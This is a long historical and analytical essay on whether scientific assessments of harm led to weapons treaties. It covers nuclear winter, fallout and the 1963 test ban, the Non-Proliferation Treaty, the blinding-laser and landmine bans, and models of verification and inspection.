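Soviet scientists soon published a similar result. In 1985 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a non-governmental body, issued an international assessment after consulting about 300 scientists from some 30 countries, including both superpowers. SCOPE concluded that more people might starve after a nuclear war, many of them in countries that had taken no part, than die in the explosions. This was close to a consensus risk assessment, although no government had commissioned it and it did not estimate how likely a war was.

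Estimates of the cooling then fell for a time. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model that included winds and oceans, and found cooling they thought was closer to autumn than winter, but still enough to ruin harvests. The TTAPS team reduced its estimates in 1990. Since 2007 Alan Robock and others have used modern climate models to argue that the cooling could last about a decade. However, a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, calculated in 2018 that far less soot would rise high enough to persist.

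Reagan told the New York Times in February 1985 that reputable scientists expected a nuclear war to have no winner, and he compared nuclear winter to the "year without a summer" that followed a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These statements are the best evidence that the science mattered. They deserve some weight because a leader's sense of urgency can affect how much he is willing to concede.

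Several facts weaken the case that nuclear winter research helped bring about the INF Treaty. Reagan proposed the treaty's terms in 1981 and said in April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, both before TTAPS was published in 1983. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for policies it already had, including SDI. Gorbachev credited the research thirteen years after the treaty, and he had also credited the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident with changing his view of nuclear weapons. The treaty's opening reference to the "devastating consequences for all mankind" of nuclear war repeats a phrase from the ABM Treaty of 1972.

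The treaties are stronger evidence of the governments' motives than anything the leaders said. A government that wanted to prevent nuclear winter would try to cut both arsenals until they could no longer burn enough cities to cause one. The INF Treaty left tens of thousands of warheads in place, and START I allowed each side nominally 6,000 and in practice more, many times the number TTAPS had estimated would be enough. Neither treaty limited explosive power or the targeting of cities. The two governments signed them in 1987 and 1991, when estimates of the cooling were at their mildest.

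Predictions of nuclear winter may well have strengthened Gorbachev's determination and public support for disarmament. There is little evidence that they decided whether either treaty was signed or what the treaties contained.

### A new panel, and no treaty

The UN published its own study of the climatic effects of nuclear war in 1988, after the INF Treaty and before START I. It did not commission another on that scale for almost forty years. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The UN disarmament chief Nakamitsu (2026) recalled in *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* that Ireland and New Zealand, neither of which has nuclear weapons, sponsored the proposal.

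The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war has 21 members, whom the Secretary-General chose from governments' nominations and a public call. The panel's chair said in remarks published by UNODA (2025) that members serve in a personal capacity and can commission new research. Their mandate covers climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy, from the first days after a war to the decades that follow. Their report is due at the General Assembly in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

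In 2020, the US Congress ordered the National Academies to study nuclear winter, the first such study since the 1980s. According to Scientific American's *We Need a U.N. Study of the Effects of Nuclear War*, the study excluded the effects of radioactive fallout.

Britain, France and Russia voted against the UN panel. *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, infers that governments opposed to the study know how devastating their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out. Another possible reason is that they expect to learn nothing that would change their policy. Either way, they will find it hard to see a report they tried to prevent as legitimate, even if the science is excellent.

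New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 while the panel was at work, with no successor in sight. Signed in 2010, it had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Tefera and colleagues note that the treaty's expiry left the two largest arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades.

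## Weapons treaties that followed studies of harm

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the hardest case for the view that findings about harm do not produce weapons treaties. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and an international scientific committee had reported on the health effects of such explosions five years earlier. The parties said in the preamble that they wanted to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers and the landmine ban of 1997 also followed studies of harm.

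### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 8. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, sickened people on a nearby atoll and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One crew member died. A military analysis that May found that a bomb of this size could make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Japanese officials tested tuna against very strict limits to reassure shoppers, but this turned up more contaminated fish and set off a national panic.

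Nobody disputed that heavy fallout near a test could kill, but scientists argued about the small doses that reached everyone else. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested the weapons, denied that its tests harmed public health. In June 1956 American and British scientific committees published separate reviews. The historian Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, describes the reviews as similarly reassuring about genetic damage but sharply opposed on the cancer risk from strontium-90, a fission product that collects in bone because the body treats it like calcium.

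The UN General Assembly had meanwhile created its own Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, on 3 December 1955 according to UN records. The United States and Britain supported it as a purely technical body because they wanted to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. Scientists from fifteen countries, including both superpowers, worked on its first report, published on 10 August 1958. They concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit human health. They also warned that their estimates were tentative and might be too high or too low. N.Z. Press Association's *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health* reported at the time that the committee had voted ten to three against a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt to tests.

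A working paper, the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958), shows how experts could turn fallout into a number of cases. The UN secretariat wrote it with some of the committee's experts, though the committee had no time to consider adopting it. The calculation for leukaemia went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much strontium-90 a year of testing puts into the stratosphere, and assume that about a tenth of what is up there falls each year.
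2. Follow it through soil and food into human bone, and work out the dose to the marrow.
3. Multiply that dose by a world population of 3 billion and by an assumed number of leukaemia cases per unit of dose.

If every dose carries some risk, each year of testing would eventually cause between 365 and 4,920 cases, compared with 6,800 from a year of natural radiation. Much of the range came from diet, because people living on rice would receive about six times the dose of people living on milk. The paper presents these as numbers that existing knowledge could not rule out, not as a forecast.

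Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, saw a draft of the committee's report in May 1958. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, he warned Washington that the report would strengthen opposition to testing, even though it showed that tests were a small hazard compared with medical and natural radiation. He expected the press to pick out the worst figures, which in that draft reached 30,000 leukaemia cases and 170,000 bone tumours a year. He wrote that few of the facts were new and many came from the American review of 1956, but that the UN's name would give them worldwide attention. If the government was moving towards suspending tests, he wanted it to say so before the report appeared.

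President Eisenhower announced a one-year suspension of testing on 22 August, twelve days after the UN report was published, on condition that the Soviet Union also stopped. The report added to pressure that was already strong, most of which came from Bravo and the public argument after it. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, which put Washington under great pressure, and in April Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had asked his advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower had been drawn to a moratorium since May 1954, when he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". Fallout had a lot to do with that reputation.

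### The experts at Geneva

Governments had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1955 without agreeing on whether violations could be detected. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told Eisenhower in 1956 that secret tests were impossible, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest weapons. In 1958 the two sides agreed to put the question to scientists, and experts from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

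Explosions in the air proved easy to detect by their sound waves, radio waves and debris, so the fallout that frightened the public was also good evidence of a violation. The CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban* records that the experts agreed ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could detect a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere by sampling its fallout 5 to 20 days later.

Vibrations are the only sign of a deep underground explosion, and the experts had data from just one, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the method they relied on. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so every distant instrument should first record an upward movement, whereas an earthquake moves the ground down first in some places. But background vibration can hide the first movement of a weak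 signal.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations. American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650. The British proposed a compromise of up to 170 stations on land and ten on ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more, and both sides accepted it. That left an estimated 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit. The experts did not settle who would decide when to send the inspectors.

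Eisenhower made his offer the day after the experts finished, and Burr and Montford credit the experts' report with making it possible. Formal talks opened on 31 October 1958. The report remained an agreed basis for a treaty for less than five months. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new underground tests showed the planned network was much weaker than everyone had thought. An Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the real number was close to zero. Soviet scientists had rightly challenged the American figures at the time, but secrecy hid the error for years.

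Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was inventing ways to break it.

Better seismology would have removed some objections to a complete ban, though perhaps not the main one. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and came down to seven, while the Soviet Union never offered more than three. Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a worry that more accurate instruments would not have eased.

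### From moratorium to treaty

The three nuclear powers stopped testing in November 1958. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union, whose delegate had wanted the UN committee to demand an immediate halt to testing, was the first to break the moratorium. It resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. The superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

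Concern about fallout grew during these years. Local surveys in the United States and Britain found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances of safety rested on too little evidence. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting children's baby teeth at the end of 1958 to measure strontium-90. Their first results, published in *Science* in November 1961, showed levels rising through the early 1950s. The teeth recorded exposure and did not show that any child was ill, but evidence of exposure was enough to worry parents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* treats the survey as part of a fight that scientists and activists won. The survey may well have helped win public support for the treaty, but Eisenhower had proposed a partial ban in April 1959, more than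 two years before the first results were published.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to want an agreement, but talks on a complete test ban still failed over inspections. In June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University in Washington, and Khrushchev told the Americans it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, an idea he had rejected until that spring. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, talks began in Moscow on 15 July, negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, foreign ministers signed it on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

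Both leaders also had strategic motives. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and hoped a treaty would put pressure on China, which was close to its first test. His negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China too. Soviet leaders worried about a West German bomb. Francis Gavin, quoted by the Strauss Center (2013), sees the treaty as a way for the superpowers to signal respect for each other's position.

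These motives explain the wish for a treaty better than the choice of a partial ban. A new nuclear state could develop a bomb by testing underground, so a government whose main aim was to stop proliferation would have wanted a complete ban. Some of Kennedy's advisers made this point but thought the partial ban worth trying.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Underground testing was partly a response to fallout. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. Concern about fallout led his team to develop explosions that stayed sealed in rock.

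Some of the treaty's wording is plainly about health, or at least contamination. It bans even underground tests if radioactive debris escapes beyond the country's borders. But it also bans explosions far out in space, which would expose almost nobody to radiation. The ability to detect tests better explains that provision. Eisenhower's 1959 offer covered only tests he called "policeable", meaning those under water and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. By 1963 both sides believed they could also monitor space without inspectors, so they included it.

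The difficulty of detecting underground tests does not explain why the largest ones remained legal. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground explosions above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which American experts then took to mean about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later, though the two sides still disagreed about inspections and smaller tests. They could have returned to a similar threshold in 1963, but the treaty they signed that year has no threshold.

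The weapons establishments did not want a test ban. According to War on the Rocks, they were concerned with whether underground tests could provide the same military and scientific benefits as tests above ground. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that only energetic testing in every environment would keep the United States ahead. They accepted the Limited Test Ban Treaty after the White House met their conditions on future testing and monitoring. By then Soviet scientists had also developed methods for testing underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

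Whether tests could be detected mostly explains which ones were banned, but the ban did little to slow the arms race and made testing more expensive. Its obvious benefit was ending the tests the public hated. If those tests had not produced fallout, it is hard to see why either government would have settled for the ban.

### The verdict on the test ban

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN radiation committee's reports of 1958 and 1962 laid the scientific grounds for the treaty. The answers to the first three of the four questions support this account. There was a report on harm, experts from rival blocs had agreed on it, and it preceded both the American offer of a partial ban and the final Soviet acceptance. In 1955, before the committee met, the Soviet Union had proposed ending tests, but as part of a general disarmament plan.

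Without any research on fallout, the 1963 treaty would probably not have been concluded, or would have been quite different. If only the UN committee had been missing, a similar treaty would probably still have followed, because Bravo, the national reviews and the local surveys would have alarmed the public anyway. The committee mainly made fallout harder for Washington and London to dismiss, since their own scientists had put their names to its report. This fits well with Higuchi's account, which describes a worldwide struggle over acceptable risk among official committees, housewives, geneticists and Soviet propagandists, and gives some of the credit for the treaty to new methods of underground testing.

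Later research has supported the concern about fallout. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* cites an estimate that the tests exposed the world's population to a total radiation dose 50 times that from the Chernobyl accident. A 2001 US government study tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

France and China refused to sign. China carried out 22 more atmospheric tests after its first, the last in 1980, and France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. Both had access to the same science as everyone else, but they had begun testing later and had more to lose by stopping.

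### The 1967 report and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The timing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the assessment-then-treaty model, but only part of the assessment was about harm. The General Assembly asked for a study of nuclear weapons in December 1966, a group of twelve experts delivered a unanimous report in October 1967, and governments began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968. The experts described what nuclear explosions would do to cities and to people far away. They also advised governments that might be tempted to build a bomb, estimating what a nuclear force would cost and doubting that it would make a country safer.

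The superpowers did not wait for the report. Ireland had campaigned for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in 1965, and they submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967, more than a month before the report came out. Their chief dispute had been over an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with European allies, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to a bomb. They reached agreement after the United States let the plan drop, and they did not need a new estimate of blast damage to do so.

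The report might have had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons, which were still bargaining over inspection, civil nuclear power and the superpowers' promise to disarm. There is some evidence against this too. India and France each had a senior atomic energy official among the twelve experts, but France did not join the treaty until 1992 and India never has. The 1967 report passes the first two questions, but it came too late for the main decision and probably did not change the outcome.

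### Blinding lasers

A laser can burn the retina before a person can blink. In the 1980s, armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were developing lasers that could dazzle or blind. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and published the proceedings in 1993.

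The participants included eye specialists, laser scientists, psychologists, lawyers and military officers. Surgeons could do very little for a retina that a laser had destroyed, and adults who lose their sight suddenly often suffer severe depression. This medical evidence helped answer the strongest objection to a ban, which was moral rather than scientific. It seemed perverse to forbid soldiers to blind an enemy they could lawfully kill. Supporters of a ban answered that most wounded soldiers recover to some degree, whereas a weapon designed to blind would disable nearly everyone it hit for life. International law had long prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the doctors helped to show why blinding lasers might be among them.

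Governments adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons in Vienna on 13 October 1995, as an addition to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. It prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it does not prohibit making or keeping them, and it has no inspections. It also does not cover accidental blinding by lasers with another military purpose, so armies could keep their laser range-finders and guidance systems. When the protocol was adopted, no army had used blinding lasers widely, although a Chinese company was advertising one for sale.

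The United States resisted a ban until September 1995, when Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind. Human Rights Watch had published details of American laser programmes that year, and members of Congress had objected. American forces also rely heavily on eyesight and optical equipment, so cheap blinding lasers in other hands would have seriously threatened them.

This protocol comes closer than any other weapons agreement to the model of assessing harm first and then negotiating a treaty. The study of harm was international and came years before the decision, and without it governments might never have negotiated on the subject. However, the ICRC meetings had no mandate from governments, and the participants did not all agree that a new law was needed. The stakes were also very low, because hardly anyone had the weapon and few generals wanted it. The protocol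 shows that an expert study can bring about a ban under those conditions.

### Landmines

The landmine ban fits only loosely with these cases. Governments signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, in December 1997, after a campaign by charities, mine victims and sympathetic states such as Canada. War surgeons had reported on the injuries for years, and the evidence was overwhelming. But no international panel was needed to establish that mines maim children, and the campaigners relied on photographs and testimony as much as on statistics.

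A 1996 study of military utility, also commissioned by the ICRC, examined conflicts going back to the Second World War and found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had made much difference to the outcome. The finding was useful to governments that wanted to sign the treaty and had to overrule their generals. The United States, Russia and China were not persuaded and did not join.

### What the cases share with ozone and climate

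These agreements all followed a report on harm, and most had two other things in common. The people at risk included bystanders or a government's own citizens, and governments could give up the banned activity while keeping most of what they valued.

| Agreement | Who was at risk | What governments or firms could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | People everywhere, including in the testing countries | Underground tests |
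| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Everyone, in a future nuclear war | Existing arsenals for five powers, civil nuclear energy for all |
| Blinding laser protocol | Soldiers on every side | Lasers for aiming and guidance |
| Landmine ban | Mostly civilians, often long after a war | Anti-vehicle mines |
| Montreal Protocol | People everywhere | Refrigerators and spray cans, with substitutes for CFCs |
| Kyoto Protocol | People everywhere, though unequally | Few cheap substitutes for fossil fuels at the time |

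Public campaigns were decisive for landmines and very important for the test ban. They mattered less for lasers, where most of the pressure came from a few organisations late in the process, and hardly at all for the superpowers' agreement on non-proliferation.

Of these treaties, the Partial Test Ban most resembles the Montreal Protocol. In both cases, scientists understood how the damage happened but not how bad it would be, the damage crossed borders, and engineers had found another way to do the same job. American CFC producers came to accept controls as substitutes became available, much as the Joint Chiefs accepted a ban that let them test underground. The Wilson Center's *Political Fallout*, a notice about Higuchi's book, calls the 1963 treaty one of the first agreements on a human-caused global environmental problem. If that is right, the treaty is a weaker counterexample than it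 looks. Evidence of harm led to controls on pollution from nuclear testing, while the development of nuclear weapons continued.

Climate change also harms bystanders and has prompted public campaigns, and its scientific assessment is far better than in any of the weapons cases. But in the 1990s governments had no cheap replacement for fossil fuels. Recent withdrawals from the landmine ban show how much having a replacement matters. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention because they decided they might need anti-personnel mines to defend their borders, though they did not dispute the harm mines do to civilians.

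## Why weapons treaties could be signed without an agreed risk assessment

Finland and its neighbours left the landmine convention because their view of Russia had changed. Reports on harm often existed when governments made earlier decisions on weapons, but the governments' views of their rivals usually mattered more. Weapons might differ from pollution in this respect for five plausible reasons, all of which have problems.

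### Five possible reasons

Armies intend the harm that weapons do. Engineers design a nerve gas to kill people, and they test it until they are sure it will, so their government doesn't need foreign scientists to confirm that it is deadly. Governments had also seen what gas did in the First World War and what a nuclear bomb did to Hiroshima. By contrast, nobody meant CFCs to destroy ozone, so chemists had to discover that they could.

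Other harms were less familiar. In 1969, UN experts found no clear evidence that anyone had used germs as modern weapons, and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Fallout, like ozone loss, was an unintended side effect, and studies of it did influence a treaty. Familiarity also can't explain why governments sign, because they had known about gas since 1915 but did not ban its possession until 1993.

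Governments may also be more uncertain about a rival's behaviour than about a weapon's effects. A foreign government may hide its plans from scientists and change them once it knows what the scientists are planning, which makes it harder to study than a chemical such as chlorine. In 1972, no scientific panel could have told the US government whether the Soviet Union would comply with the Biological Weapons Convention. Scientists can still reduce this kind of uncertainty, for example by working out which secret nuclear tests seismometers would miss, or how a rival would probably respond to a missile defence. Such work helped with several treaties, but it dealt with cheating and strategy rather than the harm a weapon would do.

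Secrecy is a weaker explanation than it seems for why scientific advice stayed national. Governments classify what their weapons can do, but experts from rival countries still agreed on the effects of radiation in 1958 and of germs and gas in 1969. Secrecy kept them from comparing their own countries' arsenals, but they could still describe what weapons of that kind would do to a city.

Treaties may have been possible because few governments had to agree, though the United States and the Soviet Union also failed to agree many times. Their diplomats chaired the main disarmament conference together and worked out the text of the Biological Weapons Convention between them, as they had for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a treaty on the seabed, according to a history by the U.S. Department of State. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two governments also used arms control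 to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which gave them a reason to agree that had little to do with any particular weapon. Many governments can also agree on a treaty, at least if the main military powers stay out. Tefera and colleagues count 111 signatories to the ban on cluster munitions, which the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

Finally, leaders can act on a trigger event without waiting for a study. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American Foreign Service Association, describes the Cuban Missile Crisis as the first impetus for true nuclear arms control. The partial test ban followed within ten months. But the crisis did not settle the dispute over inspections that prevented a complete ban, and the gassing of Halabja led first to a conference and only years later to a treaty.

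A crisis can also provide some of the information that a risk assessment would. Kennedy and Khrushchev already knew that hydrogen bombs were destructive, but the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 taught them about probability, by showing how easily they might end up using the bombs without intending to. Trigger events like this one therefore supply some evidence of risk themselves, but it comes from experience and doesn't require anyone to agree on a text.

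### What a government has to compare

The difference between pollution and weapons is easier to see as a difference between two calculations. For a shared hazard, acting pays when

probability of the damage × size of the damage > cost of preventing it.

Suppose the damage would be 1,000 and prevention would cost 50, in the same unit. Prevention is worthwhile if the probability of the damage is above 5 per cent. If governments believe it is 2 per cent, the expected damage is 20 and they should do nothing. If an assessment raises their estimate to 10 per cent, the expected damage becomes 100 and they should act. Raising the estimate from 10 to 20 per cent would not change that decision, because prevention was already worthwhile.

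Countries that agree on a risk assessment may still need a treaty to assure each of them that the others will pay their share. In a group of ten equal countries, each faces a tenth of the damage and a tenth of the cost of preventing it. If the probability of the damage is 10 per cent, a country that acts alone spends 5 to remove a tenth of the danger, which is worth only 1 to itself. If all ten act, each spends 5 and gains 10, so they can see from the assessment that the danger is worth removing.

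Both explanations of the ozone treaty fit this calculation. Scientists raised the estimated probability of damage, and companies developed substitutes that lowered the cost of preventing it.

For a weapon, a government compares different things. Agreeing pays when

gain from mutual restraint > chance that the rival cheats undetected × loss if it does.

The gain includes money saved and a lower risk of war. The loss depends largely on how useful the weapon is militarily, because a rival's secret stock of a useless weapon does little damage to anyone's security. The numbers below are invented, and only their rough order matters.

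| Agreement | Gain from restraint | Chance of undetected cheating | Loss if it happens | Chance × loss | Does agreeing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological ban without inspections | 3 | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Chemical ban without inspections | 10 | 50% | 40 | 20 | No |
| Chemical ban with inspections | 10 | 15% | 40 | 6 | Yes |
| Missile limits without satellites | 20 | 40% | 100 | 40 | No |
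| Missile limits with satellites | 20 | 5% | 100 | 5 | Yes |

The United States could accept a ban on biological weapons without inspections because its officials thought a Soviet violation would do them little harm. Chemical weapons were more useful, so a ban on them had to wait until the Soviet Union would admit inspectors. Missiles mattered most, but the two sides could agree to limit them because each could count the other's launchers from space.

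An agreed estimate of harm has little effect on this calculation, because the decision depends on the gain from a ban relative to the loss, and a deadlier weapon can raise both. If a study showed that gas was twice as deadly as everyone had thought, the gain from a ban might double, but the loss from being the only side without gas would double too. In the table, a chemical ban without inspections would then offer a gain of 20 against an expected loss of 40, and governments would still refuse it.

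This reasoning fails when a weapon harms the country that owns it. Fallout from American tests fell on Americans, so the United States had some reason to stop testing whatever the Soviet Union did. That may be why studies of harm influenced the test ban more than the chemical treaty.

The weapon calculation has more trouble explaining the response to research on nuclear winter. If a country's own attack might cool the climate enough to ruin its harvests, hidden missiles are worth less to it, and its rivals should worry less about cheating. The research should therefore have made deeper cuts easier to agree, but it had little visible effect on the treaties. Leaders may have already expected a nuclear war to ruin both sides, so the added danger of cooling changed little, or they may not have calculated this way.

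### Military utility and the ease of checking

Anyone can choose numbers that fit treaties after the fact, so the calculation needs evidence from before the signing. The biological treaty provides some. A witness told the U.S. Senate that chemical weapons are somewhat easier to monitor than biological ones, yet governments banned biological weapons first. Ease of monitoring alone can't explain that order, which makes sense only if governments expected to lose less from a biological violation.

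American officials made the same point in Geneva. According to the U.S. Department of State, they also pointed out that countries keeping gas as a deterrent would be reluctant to give it up without reliable assurance that others had done the same.

The distinction is also older than nuclear weapons. In a UN legal note on the Biological Weapons Convention, the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021) quotes a draft that governments discussed at the League of Nations disarmament conference, which began in 1932. Under it, they would have given up the use of gas "subject to reciprocity" but the use of germs "unreservedly". The conference failed and the draft never became law, but governments were already more willing to give up germs than gas without conditions, nearly forty years before the UN experts wrote their report.

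Some thought the loss from biological cheating could be large. Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, later testified that even small amounts of biological weapons can be militarily significant and that states can produce them quickly, according to International Information Programs, a US government information service. She concluded that ordinary verification tools were of limited use. If the loss in the first row of the table were 10 instead of 2, the expected loss would be 6, twice the gain, and Washington should have refused the treaty. The calculation therefore explains why American officials signed, given what they believed, but does not show that their beliefs were right.

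### When inspection reveals too much

Governments often refuse inspections, which would be hard to explain if inspections reduced the chance of cheating without any drawbacks, as they do in the table. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers the best-known explanation for these refusals.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't agree to limit their weapons. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could in principle agree on whatever balance of power their weapons would produce, build fewer of them and share the savings. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere. In their view, states refuse because inspectors who can find a banned missile can also find things like weak defences, other weapons and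 good targets.

Their model has two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The argument goes as follows:

1. In a deal, the first state stays unarmed and the second offers it better terms in whatever they are disputing.
2. The first state will keep the deal only if cheating is likely enough to cost it those better terms. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
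3. More monitoring also gives the second state more military information. Past some point it would do better to attack or outbuild the first state than to keep the deal. This sets a maximum.
4. If spies and satellites alone reach the minimum, the two can make a deal without inspections.
5. If not, they need inspections, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The minimum comes from an inequality. Leaving out the discount that the two states apply to future benefits, it is

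[s + m(1 − s)] × R ≥ s × A − k.

*s* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *m* is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the reward a cheat would lose, *A* is the advantage the new weapons would bring, and *k* is what the attempt costs. Suppose *s* is 20 per cent, *R* is 10, *A* is 40 and *k* is 1. The right side is then 7 and the left side is 2 + 8*m*, so monitoring must catch at least 62.5 per cent of attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the inspected state can safely allow only enough access to catch 50 per cent, there is no deal. A deal becomes possible if a new instrument reveals less about other weapons and so raises the safe maximum to 70 per cent.

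The model implies that the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. The watching state would see a violation as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a treaty.

The model assumes that a government would respond to a violation it detected. According to the foreword to a 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the process of negotiation. This criticism has some merit, as the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but withdrew only in 2019. If governments are slow to punish the violations they detect, better monitoring helps less than the model implies.

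### Battleships, missiles and palaces

Coe and Vaynman's clearest evidence comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships in treaties signed in Washington and London but could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. The British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have been harder to verify, because a government could quickly turn conscripts and civil aircraft to military use.

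Inspectors could have checked land and air forces, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany, and France insisted on such checks. Britain refused because its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and it was safe only as long as other countries didn't know. The head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if the French saw how little Britain had, they would stop believing its promise to help defend them against Germany.

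This comparison is strong because largely the same governments made both decisions in the same years. It also weakens the idea that treaties come about because few states need to agree, since the number of great powers was much the same for battleships and bombers. The great powers also had no scientific dispute about what a bomber could do.

The Cold War evidence is richer but harder to interpret. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman compare the failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze strategic forces with the SALT I agreement of 1972. The 1964 plan required inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked them too, partly because inspectors might learn how American warheads got past defences. By 1972, satellites could monitor launchers well enough that inspecting them was unnecessary.

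Better satellites were surely part of the reason, but by then the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up with the United States in missiles. It had put many of its missiles in silos, which made them easier to distinguish from the rockets that launched spacecraft.

Coe and Vaynman describe how both governments revised their view of the danger from inspections under the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American stealth and radar projects. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At the one Soviet plant that Americans could monitor continuously, an X-ray scanner measured part of each missile without showing the rest. Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres too large.

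Soviet political leaders came to think that their generals were mainly hiding incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff warned that inspectors of Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame". The politicians outvoted him. Embarrassment did not threaten the country, and inspections would also help Gorbachev monitor his own army. But it is hard to tell whether Soviet leaders wanted a treaty because they had come to see inspections as safe, or took that view because they already wanted one.

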